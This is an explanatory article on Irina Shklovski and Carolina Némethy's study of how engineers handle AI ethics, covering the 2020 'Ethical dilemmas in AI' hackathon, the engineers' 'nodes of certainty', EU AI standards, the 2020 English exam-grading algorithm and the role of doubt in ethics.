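# Irina Shklovski and Carolina Némethy on certainty and doubt in AI ethics for engineers

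## What did Shklovski and Némethy study, and how?

"Nodes of certainty and spaces for doubt in AI ethics for engineers" is a research article by Irina Shklovski and Carolina Némethy on how working engineers deal with ethical problems in artificial intelligence (AI). Shklovski and Némethy argue that engineers need familiar, dependable practices to act on, such as documentation and standards, and call these practices nodes of certainty. They argue that engineers also need room to doubt these practices, and that ethics consists of this doubting.

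Shklovski is Professor of Communication and Computing at the University of Copenhagen, and Linköping University's page *Irina Shklovski* also lists her as a visiting professor. She researches privacy, responsible technology design and the powerlessness people feel about mass data collection. Némethy is an anthropologist. At Copenhagen she did an ethnographic study of AI developers' ethical dilemmas, and by the time the article came out she was a doctoral fellow in visual anthropology at the Arctic University of Norway.

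The article appeared in the journal *Information, Communication & Society*. It went online in January 2022, the publication date given in a note on the Association of Nordic Engineers' page *Listen to the Engineers*. It is listed in volume 26, issue 1, pages 37 to 53, with the date 2 January 2023, in the bibliography of *You are doing it wrong* (Rattay, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Shklovski supervised. The data come from "Ethical dilemmas in AI", a two-day online event in September 2020 that its organisers called a hackathon. A hackathon is usually a programming marathon, but nobody built software at this one. Shklovski and Némethy explain in an endnote that they wanted to "hack ethics in AI".

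Another endnote cites the Association of Nordic Engineers' *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* (2021) for the event's goals and structure. Shklovski and Némethy wrote this public account with their partner organisations. It came out on 14 January 2021, according to DataEthics.eu's *Listen to the Engineers* (2021). The definitions of the three gaps and the procedural details given here come from the Association's report unless another source is named. In the article, Shklovski and Némethy build an argument on the discussions.

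### The problem in 2020

By 2020, engineers could find ethical advice on AI in many documents. These included *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body that also writes technical standards, and *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from an expert group of the European Commission. The organisers complained in the 2021 report that most such documents gave no clear directions for achieving their principles. They also didn't cover what might happen if a project achieved some principles and missed others, yet they left engineers with a fair amount of the responsibility. Engineers at the hackathon knew the codes of conduct of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, but found them too vague to apply to the particular systems they might build.

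The organisers divided this problem into three gaps. The *translation gap* is the distance between social ideas such as fairness or dignity and the defined terms engineers work with. One of the hackathon's cases, the British school grades of summer 2020, illustrates it. After the pandemic forced the cancellation of exams, an algorithm set pupils' grades partly from their schools' past results. "Fair" could mean that the year's grades matched those of earlier years overall, or that no strong pupil lost a grade for attending a weak school. An engineer can write either meaning into a specification, but can't tell from the word "fair" which one to choose.

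A team that aims to build ethics into a system "by design" may not know how to do it, a problem called the *implementation gap*. One example from the 2021 report is explainability, the capacity of a system or its makers to account for the system's decisions. The engineers agreed that explainability mattered, and researchers had put a great deal of effort into methods for it, but how much explanation is enough remained an open question.

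The third is the *accountability gap*, where it is unclear who answers to whom, and how, for what a system does. Erik Mowinckel, one of the participants, imagined a machine learning system that seven teams had worked on at different stages. If it makes mistakes, he asked, "whose fault is that?"

Publishing more guidelines has not closed the first of these gaps. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) reports that hundreds are now available, and cites a survey from the same year by Evans and Maris in which respondents had particular difficulty translating ethics requirements into design measures.

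### The hackathon

The format had a forerunner in a workshop held on 25 September 2018 by the Association of Nordic Engineers, a joint body of engineers' unions in the Nordic countries, and the IT University of Copenhagen. It brought together engineers and students who knew AI and its applications, according to the association's summary of the results, *Nordic engineers' stand on artificial intelligence and ethics*. Shklovski, then at the IT University, developed the workshop with Baki Cakici, the university's ETHOS Lab and affiliated researchers, according to IT University of Copenhagen's *Results from AI & Ethics Hackathon* (2018). Participants received a framing paper in advance, in which the researchers surveyed the current debate. They agreed on working definitions of AI and ethics, split into five groups to discuss one issue each from their own professional experience, and then drafted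 guidelines. The longer account, IT University of Copenhagen's *Nordic engineers' stand on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, ends in ten guidelines, including requests for spaces to discuss AI and ethics (the first) and for internal standards and checklists (the third), both of which came up again two years later.

In 2020 the association had three partners: the IEEE, the Danish think tank DataEthics.eu and Shklovski's team in the computer science department of the University of Copenhagen. The event ran online from nine to noon on 3 and 4 September. In a call for participants, IEEE Region 8, the institute's division for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described it as free and by invitation only. Engineers working with AI could apply, as could researchers and students. IEEE Region 8's *Hackathon "Ethical dilemmas in AI"*, a separate announcement, gave a planned size of about 50, half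 from the IEEE and half from the Nordic association. The 2021 report contains no attendance figure.

Attendees included members of engineering unions in Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Iceland and Finland, and IEEE members from the United Kingdom, Spain, Portugal, Russia and the United States. Most were practitioners. Some worked on policy or standards, a few did academic research on the topic, and several had already helped the IEEE with *Ethically Aligned Design*.

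The Copenhagen researchers gave participants a new framing paper to read before the event. In it, they summarised existing principles and guidelines and asked readers to think about the gaps between principles and practice. Participants then filled in an anonymous online questionnaire. Most respondents knew several of the standards and guidelines on AI ethics, but engineers were not actively using many of them. The organisers published this result without numbers. They say they based the event's framework on it, including the questions about challenges, responsibilities and concerns.

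On the day, the participants worked in four groups, each with one of the organisers as facilitator. Each group chose a real case in its field:

- The DataEthics.eu group, on healthcare and tracking, took a companion robot.
- The Nordic association's group, on employment, took surveillance software that tracks workers' productivity.
- The IEEE's group, on healthcare and ageing, took a project, funded by Novo Nordisk, that collected health data to predict healthy ageing.
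- The University of Copenhagen's group, on education, took the prediction of students' grades, with the recent disputes over British exams and the International Baccalaureate as examples.

The organisers structured the discussion with guiding questions. Each group defined its problem from an engineering point of view, worked out which responsibilities and obligations engineers should take on, and then listed the practices, guidelines and knowledge engineers would need to meet them. The cases were also meant to let people discuss ethical problems without admitting to any of their own, though anyone could bring in personal experience.

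The next exercise used a tool called "What If Everyone In The World", from VIRT-EU, a project that Shklovski had recently completed. Each group took a product or service from its earlier discussion and imagined that everyone in the world used it. For example, a productivity tracker used in every workplace, rather than in one office, raises questions that its developers may never have considered. The groups then asked what the original developers might have overlooked, which principles or guidelines could have prevented the oversight, and whose job it was to think of such things. Finally, they asked who should be held accountable if problems came to light, in what way, and to whom.

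Finally, each group presented its conclusions to everyone else. After a long joint discussion, the participants agreed on nine proposals, which became the basis of the 2021 report.

The organisers recorded everything, with the participants' consent, and asked speakers to flag any remark that should stay out of the notes. Only the Nordic association held the registration data. After transcribing the recordings, the researchers deleted the video and analysed the transcripts without names. They kept a separate key to the speakers because every participant had asked for quotations to be directly attributed. After the analysis, they identified who had spoken the passages they had picked as representative. All participants could comment on the draft, and those quoted had to approve their quotations before publication. In their account of the method, the researchers do not explain how they sorted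 the transcripts or chose between competing readings of them.

### What the design can show

The participants had volunteered for an event on AI ethics and agreed to some hours of preparation, and several had written ethics guidance themselves. Engineers who find the subject tiresome, or who think it belongs to the legal department, probably did not attend. The quotations in the 2021 report also come disproportionately from a few articulate participants. At least seven are from Randy Soper, who often summarised group discussions, and at least four are from Ansgar Koene of the consultancy EY and the University of Nottingham, though the number of quotations is a poor measure of who spoke most.

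A more serious problem is that the framing assumed a gap between guidelines and practice before any engineer had filled in the questionnaire. The organisers announced in their invitation that the event would explore the gaps between existing guidelines and the realities of engineering practice, and Shklovski and Némethy describe the study in almost the same words in their abstract. They also report there that engineers facing uncertainty looked for responsibilities that would sustain trust and for ways "to hold the relevant parties to account", but the group exercises had asked the engineers about those things. The prominence of responsibility and accountability in the results is probably due in good part to the questions, though this is an inference from the design that nobody has tested. Prompts about deadlines or customers might have produced different worries.

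When asked who should be accountable, the engineers preferred to distribute responsibility rather than name only the individual developer or the company. They also wanted a no-blame culture, in which a workplace examines honest mistakes openly and does not punish them. None of the guiding questions contained this answer.

Some of the participants' requests matched the hosts' existing programmes. The IEEE develops standards and certification, and its Standards Association co-sponsored the event and lists the resulting report on its website. Participants, many of them IEEE members, asked for standards and certification. All four groups also called for legal protection of whistleblowers, for which the Nordic association had campaigned since 2014. This does not show that anyone steered the discussion, and engineers may have good reasons of their own for wanting these things, but the requests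 are weaker evidence than they would be if made in a neutral setting. The agreement between the 2018 and 2020 events is also weaker evidence than it seems. The association, the lead researcher and the format were largely the same, so the second event was hardly an independent check on the first.

The study is also limited by geography, since a remedy that seems workable to a Nordic union member may not work elsewhere. One participant, Inger Annie Moe, pointed out that the discussion assumed a European workplace, where individuals have quite a lot of influence over their work. She thought people in more hierarchical workplaces were more likely to assume that somebody else was taking responsibility. Later research partly supports her. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, describes Norwegian practitioners who stressed equity and the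 voice of users, in line with their country's tradition of participatory design. It also covers a comparison in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income differences between regions. The hackathon's sample was not unusually narrow for this field, since many of the reviewed studies that reported gender and race noted that they had too many Western, white and male participants.

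So the study is suited to showing how well-informed engineers reason about a concrete case when they can argue with colleagues, and to producing ideas that a larger survey could test. It cannot establish how many engineers want certification, or whether AI engineers in general see accountability as their main difficulty.

The self-selection strengthens one of the study's results. If many guidelines went unused in a group this interested in AI ethics, which included several contributors to a major guideline, use among other engineers was probably even lower. This is also an inference, and the missing response figures weaken it. In the wider literature, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* similarly reports that practitioners who recognise the values of responsible AI in principle do not always prioritise them in their daily work.

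## What certainty did the engineers ask for?

The engineers at the hackathon had heard of the ethical guidelines for AI but made little use of them. They spent much of the event discussing what would help them more. In the Association of Nordic Engineers' 2021 report, the organisers sorted this discussion into four concerns and six nodes of certainty.

### Four linked concerns

The organisers connect four concerns: transparency and documentation, explainability, responsibility and accountability, and governance. Engineers document a system, which makes it transparent to people outside the team. Nobody can explain the system's decisions without that transparency, and it is hard to hold the right people responsible for decisions nobody can explain. Governance covers all of this because it settles who must do what and who answers to whom.

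The weakest step in the chain is from documents to explanations. A bank could record every step in training a neural network and still not know why it turned down a particular customer. Randy Soper called explanation "an obligation, a challenge, and a design choice". Engineers owe explanations to the people who rely on a system, but they can't explain everything, and they have to build in the means of explaining. Erik Mowinckel argued that fully explainable AI would mean giving up machine learning, but that a system nobody can explain at all is "obviously extremely dangerous". Mikael Anneroth of Ericsson Research thought it more interesting to know why a system gave a specific response than to see its source code. Ansgar Koene wanted explanations to cover "the thought processes of the people" who decided what the algorithm should do.

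The engineers saw responsibility as part of their profession but resisted carrying it individually. Many found it difficult to recognise an ethical issue and did not feel equipped or empowered to deal with one. Soper summarised one group's discussion as a series of questions about who has individual responsibilities, where liability lies and which incentives would support accountability. Another of Soper's summaries, on governance, included questions about licensing, insurance and audit trails. The organisers admit in the 2021 report that long discussion produced no satisfactory answer to any of those governance questions.

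### Six nodes of certainty

The organisers list six "nodes of certainty", or familiar practices to build on: documentation, testing, standards, certification, oversight and punitive measures. The list is loose, since the sentence introducing it in the 2021 report leaves out testing and standards, and punishment is hardly a familiar engineering practice.

Shklovski and Némethy do not repeat the list in the article's abstract. They mention "familiar engineering practices" there without naming any, and they want to hold "our standards, guidelines, and checklists" to account. Of these three, only standards is among the six headings. The six headings, and the limits that go with them, should therefore be credited to the 2021 report.

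Engineers already write technical documentation, such as descriptions of a system's architecture and data sources, but it is usually terse and meant for other engineers. Participants wanted it to include the reasons for decisions, in a form other readers could follow, and one wanted auditors to be able to review it "a year or two down the road". Participants also wanted engineers to record the setting a system was meant for. A robot built to care for elderly people may be unsuitable for children, and a buyer can't easily tell unless somebody has recorded the intended use. A team could treat such a record as a written agreement among colleagues, so that each engineer's responsibility is based on terms the group has accepted.

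The organisers link documentation to both the translation gap and the implementation gap, because someone has to explain internal decisions in words that users understand, and keep doing so throughout development. This takes time, and schedules are already tight. Companies also keep trade secrets, and engineers can only partly document some opaque algorithms. Automation could save time, but the organisers are wary of it where ethical reviews depend on a record of why people made their decisions.

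Testing before release is also routine. Participants wanted more of it, under real conditions, especially for neural networks and other systems that are hard to explain. "Your test needs to be public before it is released," said Paul Knutson, from the student branch of the Norwegian engineers' union NITO. Testing can partly replace explanation, because people can observe what a system does in many cases even if nobody knows why. It therefore helps with the implementation gap, and the organisers also saw it as a route to accountability.

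No set of tests covers every context, and a system that keeps learning after release is no longer quite the one that passed. Ali Hessami, vice chair of the IEEE's ethics certification programme, said that testing would not be "an adequate measure of assurance" for such systems and asked for real-time monitoring. The participants adopted a version of this in their nine proposals, which begin with public tests and move towards real-time monitoring. Because Hessami was a guest presenter, it is less clear that the request for monitoring began with the working engineers.

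Standards traditionally deal with technical matters such as safety, security and whether products work together. Participants expected to find them for ethical matters too, especially where a system could do serious harm. The IEEE was already drafting some. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists P7000, a process for dealing with ethical concerns at each stage of design, and P7001, which was to define measurable, testable levels of transparency. P7001 could help with the translation gap because engineers can test whether a system reaches a defined level, which they can't do with a general demand that it be "transparent". Somebody still has to decide which level is enough for a hospital or a school. Participants did not yet know how useful the new standards would be, and the organisers added that standards should come from an open and transparent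 process.

Certification could apply to people, products or companies. Engineers already earn certificates in fields such as information security. Many participants cared enough about ethics to spend two days discussing it, but felt they lacked the expertise to handle ethical problems well. A certificate would reassure both its holder and the holder's colleagues. Koene thought that deciding what such a certificate should cover required a public consultation, because the public would live with the results. To certify a product, an assessor would audit it against fixed criteria throughout its life. The organisers believed that standards and certification together could narrow the translation and implementation gaps by prescribing a process for reaching a desired outcome.

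The proposal to label whole companies "ethically aligned" was, in the organisers' words, "hotly contested". A company can change its practices after it has earned the label. Supporters answered that it could then lose the label, which would be a punishment. *AI Certification* (2021) makes the same argument for certification in general, that organisations gain credit for meeting a standard and "get caught if they do not". This works only if somebody keeps checking, because a single audit is evidence only about the company at that time. Products that learn after release can also change after an audit, which is a good reason to keep auditing them for as long as they are in use.

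### Who watches the system?

Oversight, the fifth node, is meant to address the implementation gap by ensuring that people follow existing standards and rules. It also requires clarity about who answers for failures. Companies in Europe already have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and the 2021 report includes a proposal for a broader ethical impact assessment. Many engineers said that commercial concerns typically outweigh ethical ones in industry, and that government pressure was one way to make companies spend time on ethics. But officials may lack the technical expertise to keep up with such a fast-moving field.

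Some participants suggested using AI systems to monitor development in real time. This is attractive because checking is tedious and a changing system needs it indefinitely. But ethical problems are often unexpected, and an automated monitor has difficulty detecting problems that nobody anticipated. Somebody also has to oversee the monitor itself. The organisers would let automation do part of the work, as long as people remained involved.

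The engineers broadly supported a third arrangement, the *human in the loop*, in which a person reviews the system's output and makes the final decision. Mowinckel, who argued for it in the most detail, said that machine learning tends to have high *sensitivity* (it flags most of the real cases) but lower *specificity* (it also raises false alarms), while human experts tend to have the opposite strengths. An expert who reviews the cases a program flags will therefore throw out many of the false alarms.

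Mowinckel also expected the pair to keep the program's high sensitivity, but it may not. Suppose a program flags 95 of 100 ill patients, and a doctor working alone would recognise 70 of the 100. If the doctor is no more likely to recognise illness in flagged patients than in others, the doctor will confirm about 67 of the 95, fewer than without the program. The pair finds more illness than the doctor alone only if the flags help the doctor recognise illness that the doctor would otherwise have missed.

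Scale is a more general problem. If a system makes a million decisions a day and each takes one minute to review, reviewing them all would take more than 2,000 people working eight hours a day. The engineers distinguished decisions that can seriously affect someone's life from those where errors do little harm, and wanted human review for the first group. This helps, but that group includes school grades, which a national exam system produces in huge numbers. The organisers also pointed out that companies often fill such reviewing jobs through gig-work platforms, which raises questions about whether the reviewers are paid fairly and whether they have the expertise that justified human review.

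The 2021 report leaves another tension unresolved. Mowinckel sees one advantage of a human expert in having somebody responsible for the outcome, which is hard to arrange when seven teams have worked on an algorithm. But the engineers generally wanted to spread responsibility, and a lone reviewer at the end of the process is easy to blame.

### Punishment and the no-blame culture

The sixth node, punitive measures, belongs to the accountability gap. Engineers agreed that companies may need the threat of a penalty before they devote resources to ethics, and many thought consequences would also motivate engineers to take training and seek certification. They wanted penalties even for individuals in cases of clearly unethical practices, but they also considered a no-blame culture paramount.

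Koene compared aviation with health care to explain the idea. When something goes wrong in aviation, he said, there is an open investigation, and people who cooperate properly do not face liability unless there is evidence of criminal neglect, so the industry can learn from its mistakes. In health care, people expect to be sued for malpractice, "so problems don't get discussed openly". The comparison simplifies, since airlines still pay compensation after crashes, but it is plausible that people are more likely to report an error if reporting it does not ruin them.

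Punishment and a no-blame culture are compatible if penalties fall on negligent companies and on individuals who do deliberate harm, while honest mistakes go unpunished. Cases in between are harder to settle. As the organisers describe it, the no-blame rule protects engineers who do not intend harm and who take an active part in discussions of ethics. Koene's account of aviation also makes an exception for criminal neglect. The organisers' rule would therefore protect an engineer who ignores a clear warning about biased data without meaning harm, but Koene's might not. All the participants debated which decisions should count as unethical and when to punish them, but the 2021 report contains no test for a case like this.

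Participants wanted engineers to record the reasons for their choices so that auditors could read them later. But an engineer who expects those notes to be used as evidence in a disciplinary case has good reason to write as little as possible.

### Did the engineers want settled answers?

One could read these requests as a wish for settled answers, where somebody else decides what is ethical and the engineers build it. Soper came closest to this position, saying that "engineering decisions are not ethical decisions, they're engineering choices in design". On this view, engineers need a framework that aligns their choices with their organisation's position on ethics.

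In the joint discussion, the engineers readily acknowledged that their design choices can have ethical implications. Soper's remark does not strictly contradict this, since a choice can affect people's lives even if the engineer who makes it never treats it as a moral question. The disagreement is over who should do the moral thinking. Soper leaves much of it to the organisation, but an organisation often has no position on the specific question. It may never have considered, for instance, which kind of fairness school grades should have. The engineer who writes the specification then decides, whether or not anyone calls it a moral decision.

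Most of the evidence in the 2021 report counts against the "settled answers" reading. The nine proposals that the participants agreed on concern records, tests, roles, training and places for discussion. None of them defines fairness or lists systems that nobody should build. According to the organisers, the main uncertainty throughout the event was whom to turn to when an ethical issue arose. Inger Annie Moe said of the dilemmas engineers face, "these are not questions that one person can give the right answer to". Mowinckel also denied that explainability had a universally correct solution.

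The engineers seem to have wanted known procedures and shared responsibility more than final moral verdicts. The main evidence against this reading is participants' enthusiasm for human review, because they treated it as a way to deal with a range of ethical concerns at once without having to solve explainability.

Interviews in Australia produced similar findings. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people who develop AI, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies, for an average of 48 minutes. They asked about the practitioners' work and then about fairness and ethics, which they deliberately left undefined. The practitioners divided responsibility among several parties, a pattern Orr and Davis call "ethical dispersion". They placed much of it with lawmakers, their own organisations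 and clients, who set the terms of the work. They kept a share for themselves, because clients rarely understood the technical choices, and assigned the rest to users and the machines.

One public-sector practitioner said the first question about any use of data was whether it was legal, and found the question of ethics "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Another, in a private company, called their employer highly ethical but could not remember what its motto stood for. A third complained that data scientists receive targets such as maximising profit "with no moral framework or support behind that", a complaint close to Soper's request. Since Orr and Davis did not use the hackathon's questions about gaps, their interviews are fairly independent evidence that practitioners look to outside rules and authorities for guidance. Their sample is small, about three quarters male and 85 per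 cent white.

Hackathon participants did not believe that an algorithm could be responsible for anything. "It's always people," said Javier Poveda Figueroa of the Catalan association for artificial intelligence. The Australian practitioners, however, assigned some responsibility to machines. The groups may have differed because the hackathon's organisers asked participants, in front of colleagues, who *should* be accountable, while the Australians were describing their own work anonymously.

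Orr and Davis warn that norms of accountability can create "webs of deflection", in which every problem remains somebody else's burden. This is the main danger in the hackathon's call for distributed responsibility. If seven teams share responsibility for a system, each needs a defined part so that an investigator can find out which part failed and answer Mowinckel's question about whose fault it is. The participants did ask for clearly defined roles, but a company could easily spread responsibility across teams without defining each team's role.

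### Certification and standards since 2021

When the Association of Nordic Engineers published the 2021 report, the IEEE had developed criteria for its Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems but had not yet launched the certification marks. The marks were meant to show customers and public bodies how an assessor had audited a product.

Standards have since gained a role in European law. In an earlier report, the Nordic association (ANE) had asked for legislation that formalises responsibility for AI and defines accountabilities. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives scoring exams and managing workers as examples of high-risk uses. These are close to two of the hackathon's cases.

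The Act sets general requirements, and *harmonised standards* are meant to supply the technical detail. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. This gives engineers who follow the standard a node of certainty with legal force.

Most of these standards do not exist yet. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest. On 19 October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published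 the reference to this standard, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A quality management standard governs how an organisation runs its work, which matches the engineers' wish for known procedures, but it is unlikely to specify which meaning of "fair" a team should build into a grading system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amends the Act to postpone its high-risk duties, partly because standards were missing. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Duties for uses such as exam scoring and worker management now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026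 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission refers companies to a code of practice, which does not bring the same presumption of compliance as standards.

The open process that the hackathon's organisers hoped for is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

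## Why do the authors say that ethics needs doubt?

The engineers at the hackathon mostly wanted procedures they could rely on. In the 2021 report, the Association of Nordic Engineers and its partners say that good governance would establish whom an engineer can turn to "in case of doubt", and they ask for places where engineers can debate and challenge current standards. Shklovski and Némethy go further in the article. They want people to cultivate "reasonable doubt", and they call the space and capacity to doubt accepted certainties "the very process of ethics".

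### The argument in six steps

Put in order, the claims in the article's abstract make this argument:

1. Nobody can fully foresee the effects of an AI system before people use it.
2. Engineers who face this uncertainty look for fixed points, the nodes of certainty.
3. Fixed points make responsible action possible, because engineers then know what others expect of them and others can hold them to it.
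4. Technology and society change together, so a fixed point that was once right can become wrong.
5. Somebody must therefore be able to question the fixed points.
6. This questioning is the process of ethics.

The best-known version of the first step is in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology*, which Shklovski and Némethy cite. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

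Shklovski and Némethy ask for "just enough" room for doubt alongside the fixed points. Because of the third step, their argument is not an attack on standards or checklists. An engineer who had to rethink every norm before each decision would never finish anything, and nobody could say which duty she had neglected.

A rule that every team must describe its training data illustrates the fourth step. The rule works for teams that collect their own data, but a team that builds on another company's language model may never see the data used to train that model. That team can follow the rule exactly and still leave out most of what shaped its system. The fifth step is that somebody has to notice that the rule no longer works.

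The sixth step is harder to accept. An engineer who refuses to falsify a safety test acts ethically without doubting anything, so doubt can't be the whole of ethics. The argument requires only the weaker claim that ethical practice goes wrong over time if nobody can question it. Dörfler and Cuthbert (2024) make a similar claim in *Dubito Ergo Sum*. They suggest that doubt is a necessary aspect of morality, and conclude that AI cannot be a moral agent because, in their view, it cannot doubt itself. The idea of ethics as a process is common in the field. For example, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025) includes the phrase "a process and not a destination".

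### Where the ideas come from

In an endnote, Shklovski and Némethy discuss *nezavershennost*, a Russian term used by the philosopher and literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin (1895–1975). Translators usually use "unfinalizability", but Shklovski and Némethy think "unfinishness" may suit their purpose better because it implies that the work of ethics can never be finished.

Bakhtin applied the idea to people and literature. In *Author and Hero in Aesthetic Activity*, an early work, he argues that an author can give a character's life a complete shape because the author stands outside it. Nobody can do this for their own life while still living it. Shklovski and Némethy extend the idea to AI ethics, but the connection is looser than it looks. For Bakhtin, people are unfinished because they can always still act differently, whereas a standard goes out of date because the world changes. The case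 for questioning standards depends on that change and would hold without Bakhtin's idea.

They also cite Bakhtin's *Toward a Philosophy of the Act*, which may be closer to an engineer's situation. Bakhtin distinguishes the general content of an act, which a theory can describe, from the act as a particular person performs it at a particular moment. Nobody else occupies that person's place, so she has no "alibi" and cannot hand responsibility to a rule. Bakhtin compares this to signing a document, where the signature creates the obligation. On this view, an engineer who approves a system because it passed every item on a checklist has still made her own decision. The checklist example is an inference from Bakhtin's text. The endnote connects only unfinishedness to the work of ethics.

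The article also cites the anthropologist Michael Lambek's collection *Ordinary Ethics* (2010). Lambek looks for ethics in everyday speech and action more than in explicit rules, which supports Shklovski and Némethy's decision to look for it in engineers' routine work. But he also holds that much of ordinary ethics is tacit, and people who do the right thing out of habit are not doubting anything. His account therefore fits the nodes of certainty better than it fits the claim that ethics consists of doubt.

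Shklovski and Némethy cite *Standards and Their Stories* (2009), a collection by the sociologists Martha Lampland and Susan Leigh Star. Lampland and Star point out that standards contain values, and that a standard that suits one community can be a nightmare for another. The article similarly calls for holding standards to account. If Lampland and Star are right, a standard may need questioning as soon as it appears, because it may never have suited some of the people it affects. Step 4 leaves out this possibility because it relies on change over time.

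Shklovski and Némethy's pairing of certainty with doubt has a parallel in anthropology. They cite Inger Sjørslev's article "Ritual Infrastructure" (Cambridge Journal of Anthropology, 2017), which compares the "roads to certainty" of two religions in Brazil. In Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion, performance and social consensus make the presence of the gods in a ritual impossible to doubt. In the Universal Church of the Kingdom of God, banknotes serve a similar purpose. In both religions, people produce certainty together, using objects and routines.

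Sjørslev's article belongs to the special section "Infrastructures of Certainty and Doubt", which grew out of a workshop in Copenhagen in January 2016, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Infrastructures of Certainty and Doubt* (2017). The editors, Matthew Carey and Morten Axel Pedersen, use "infrastructure" for the material and social forms that let people assert certainty or doubt. Another contributor, Rosie Jones McVey, describes British horse owners whose "responsible doubt" about their own methods exists alongside a rider's bodily conviction. This closely resembles the article on engineers, and the 2021 report uses the phrase "infrastructural nodes of certainty". But Sjørslev's is the only article from the section that Shklovski and Némethy list, so any wider influence is only a guess.

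The comparison with ritual is useful because it shows that people can be certain without being right. A certificate can reassure a whole profession by consensus, as a ritual reassures a congregation, even if the certified systems treat people badly.

### When trust reduces scrutiny

The organisers of the hackathon wanted to foster trust in AI systems, but they warn in the 2021 report that more trust may "diminish scrutiny" and erode the social obligations of developers. With too much trust, people may treat any decision based on data as beyond challenge, but too much distrust can make it impossible to develop AI.

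This complicates the case for every node of certainty. A label that shows a product has passed an audit is supposed to increase trust, but if it does, customers and engineers have less reason to look for faults the auditor missed. Nobody at the hackathon measured this effect, and good audits could also teach people what to look for. But the possibility gives Shklovski and Némethy a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on social change, because even a standard that never goes out of date could make people careless.

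### The exam grades of 2020

The school-grading algorithm, one of the hackathon's cases, is a good test of the argument. The 2021 report does little more than mention it, so the analysis here is the writer's own, based on the public record of events in England.

The education secretary had instructed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's model started from each school's recent results, adjusted them for the new group's performance in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. Suppose a history class had 20 pupils and nobody at the school had earned the top grade in history in recent years. Unless the new group had done much better in earlier exams than previous groups, its best pupil couldn't get the top grade either, however good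 she was.

Ofqual did document and test the model. It held a public consultation in the spring, compared several candidate models on the results of 2019, and checked whether the outcomes disadvantaged groups such as poorer pupils. It also published a technical report of more than 300 pages, but only on 13 August, the day the A-level results came out. (A-levels are the exams that English universities use for admission.)

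Teachers had not ranked pupils in 2019, so Ofqual tested the models with rankings taken from the real exam results. These tests could not show what happens when a teacher ranks pupils wrongly. The checks on groups also revealed little about individuals, because the average for poorer pupils can look normal even when one strong pupil loses a university place.

The third problem came from a sensible technical rule. Statistics are unreliable for small numbers, so pupils in groups of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, and those grades counted partly in slightly larger groups. Teachers' grades tended to be higher than the model's, and small classes are more common in private schools, so the rule favoured private-school pupils. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. After protests, the government and Ofqual dropped the model on 17 August and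 gave pupils their teachers' grades where these were higher.

The most useful doubt would have been about the target, at the very beginning. A team could test how well a model preserved the national spread of grades, but that test could not show whether the spread was the right thing to preserve. There were later opportunities for doubt too. The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts, but they would not accept the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted. In July, a parliamentary committee asked Ofqual to publish the model for scrutiny before the results, but Ofqual did not. Scotland abandoned a similar method two days before the English results.

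The case supports the claim that documents and tests are not enough, but it also exposes a weakness in the argument. People expressed doubts in time but lacked the power to make anyone act on them. A space for doubt does little good if nobody in it can change or stop the system. Doubt also didn't provide a better method. With the teachers' grades, the share of A-level entries in the top two grades rose from about a quarter to well over a third, which disadvantaged applicants from other years.

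### Doubt inside the system

Shklovski and Némethy want people to have room to doubt the practices around a system, while the political geographer Louise Amoore, in *Doubtful Algorithms*, looks for doubt inside the system. She interviewed designers of machine learning for border control. One described how he "plays with" his neural networks by adjusting the weights, comparing the risk scores with a target, and taking the model to the border operations team next door. A small change in the weights can change who gets stopped. Yet the finished system gives the officer a single number between 0 and 1, and the state acts on it. Amoore argues that the decision is now "beyond doubt", even though the designers' many uncertainties are still in the calculation.

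She therefore has little faith in keeping a human in the loop, which the engineers at the hackathon warmly supported. An officer who sees a flagged traveller does not see the thresholds and weights that produced the flag, and so cannot usefully doubt them. The exam grades had the same problem, although Ofqual's model was much simpler than a neural network. Pupils received a letter grade with no indication of how uncertain it was.

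Amoore's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The engineers who made the seals for the rocket boosters had warned against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the temperature at launch was 28°F (−2°C). NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, remarked that at that rate one could fly daily for 300 years between accidents. He asked the engineers to write their own estimates on slips of paper. Those who worked on the seals put the chance of failure at 1 in 25, and the estimate for the engines was 1 in 200. NASA's managers relied on a total that no longer showed these doubts.

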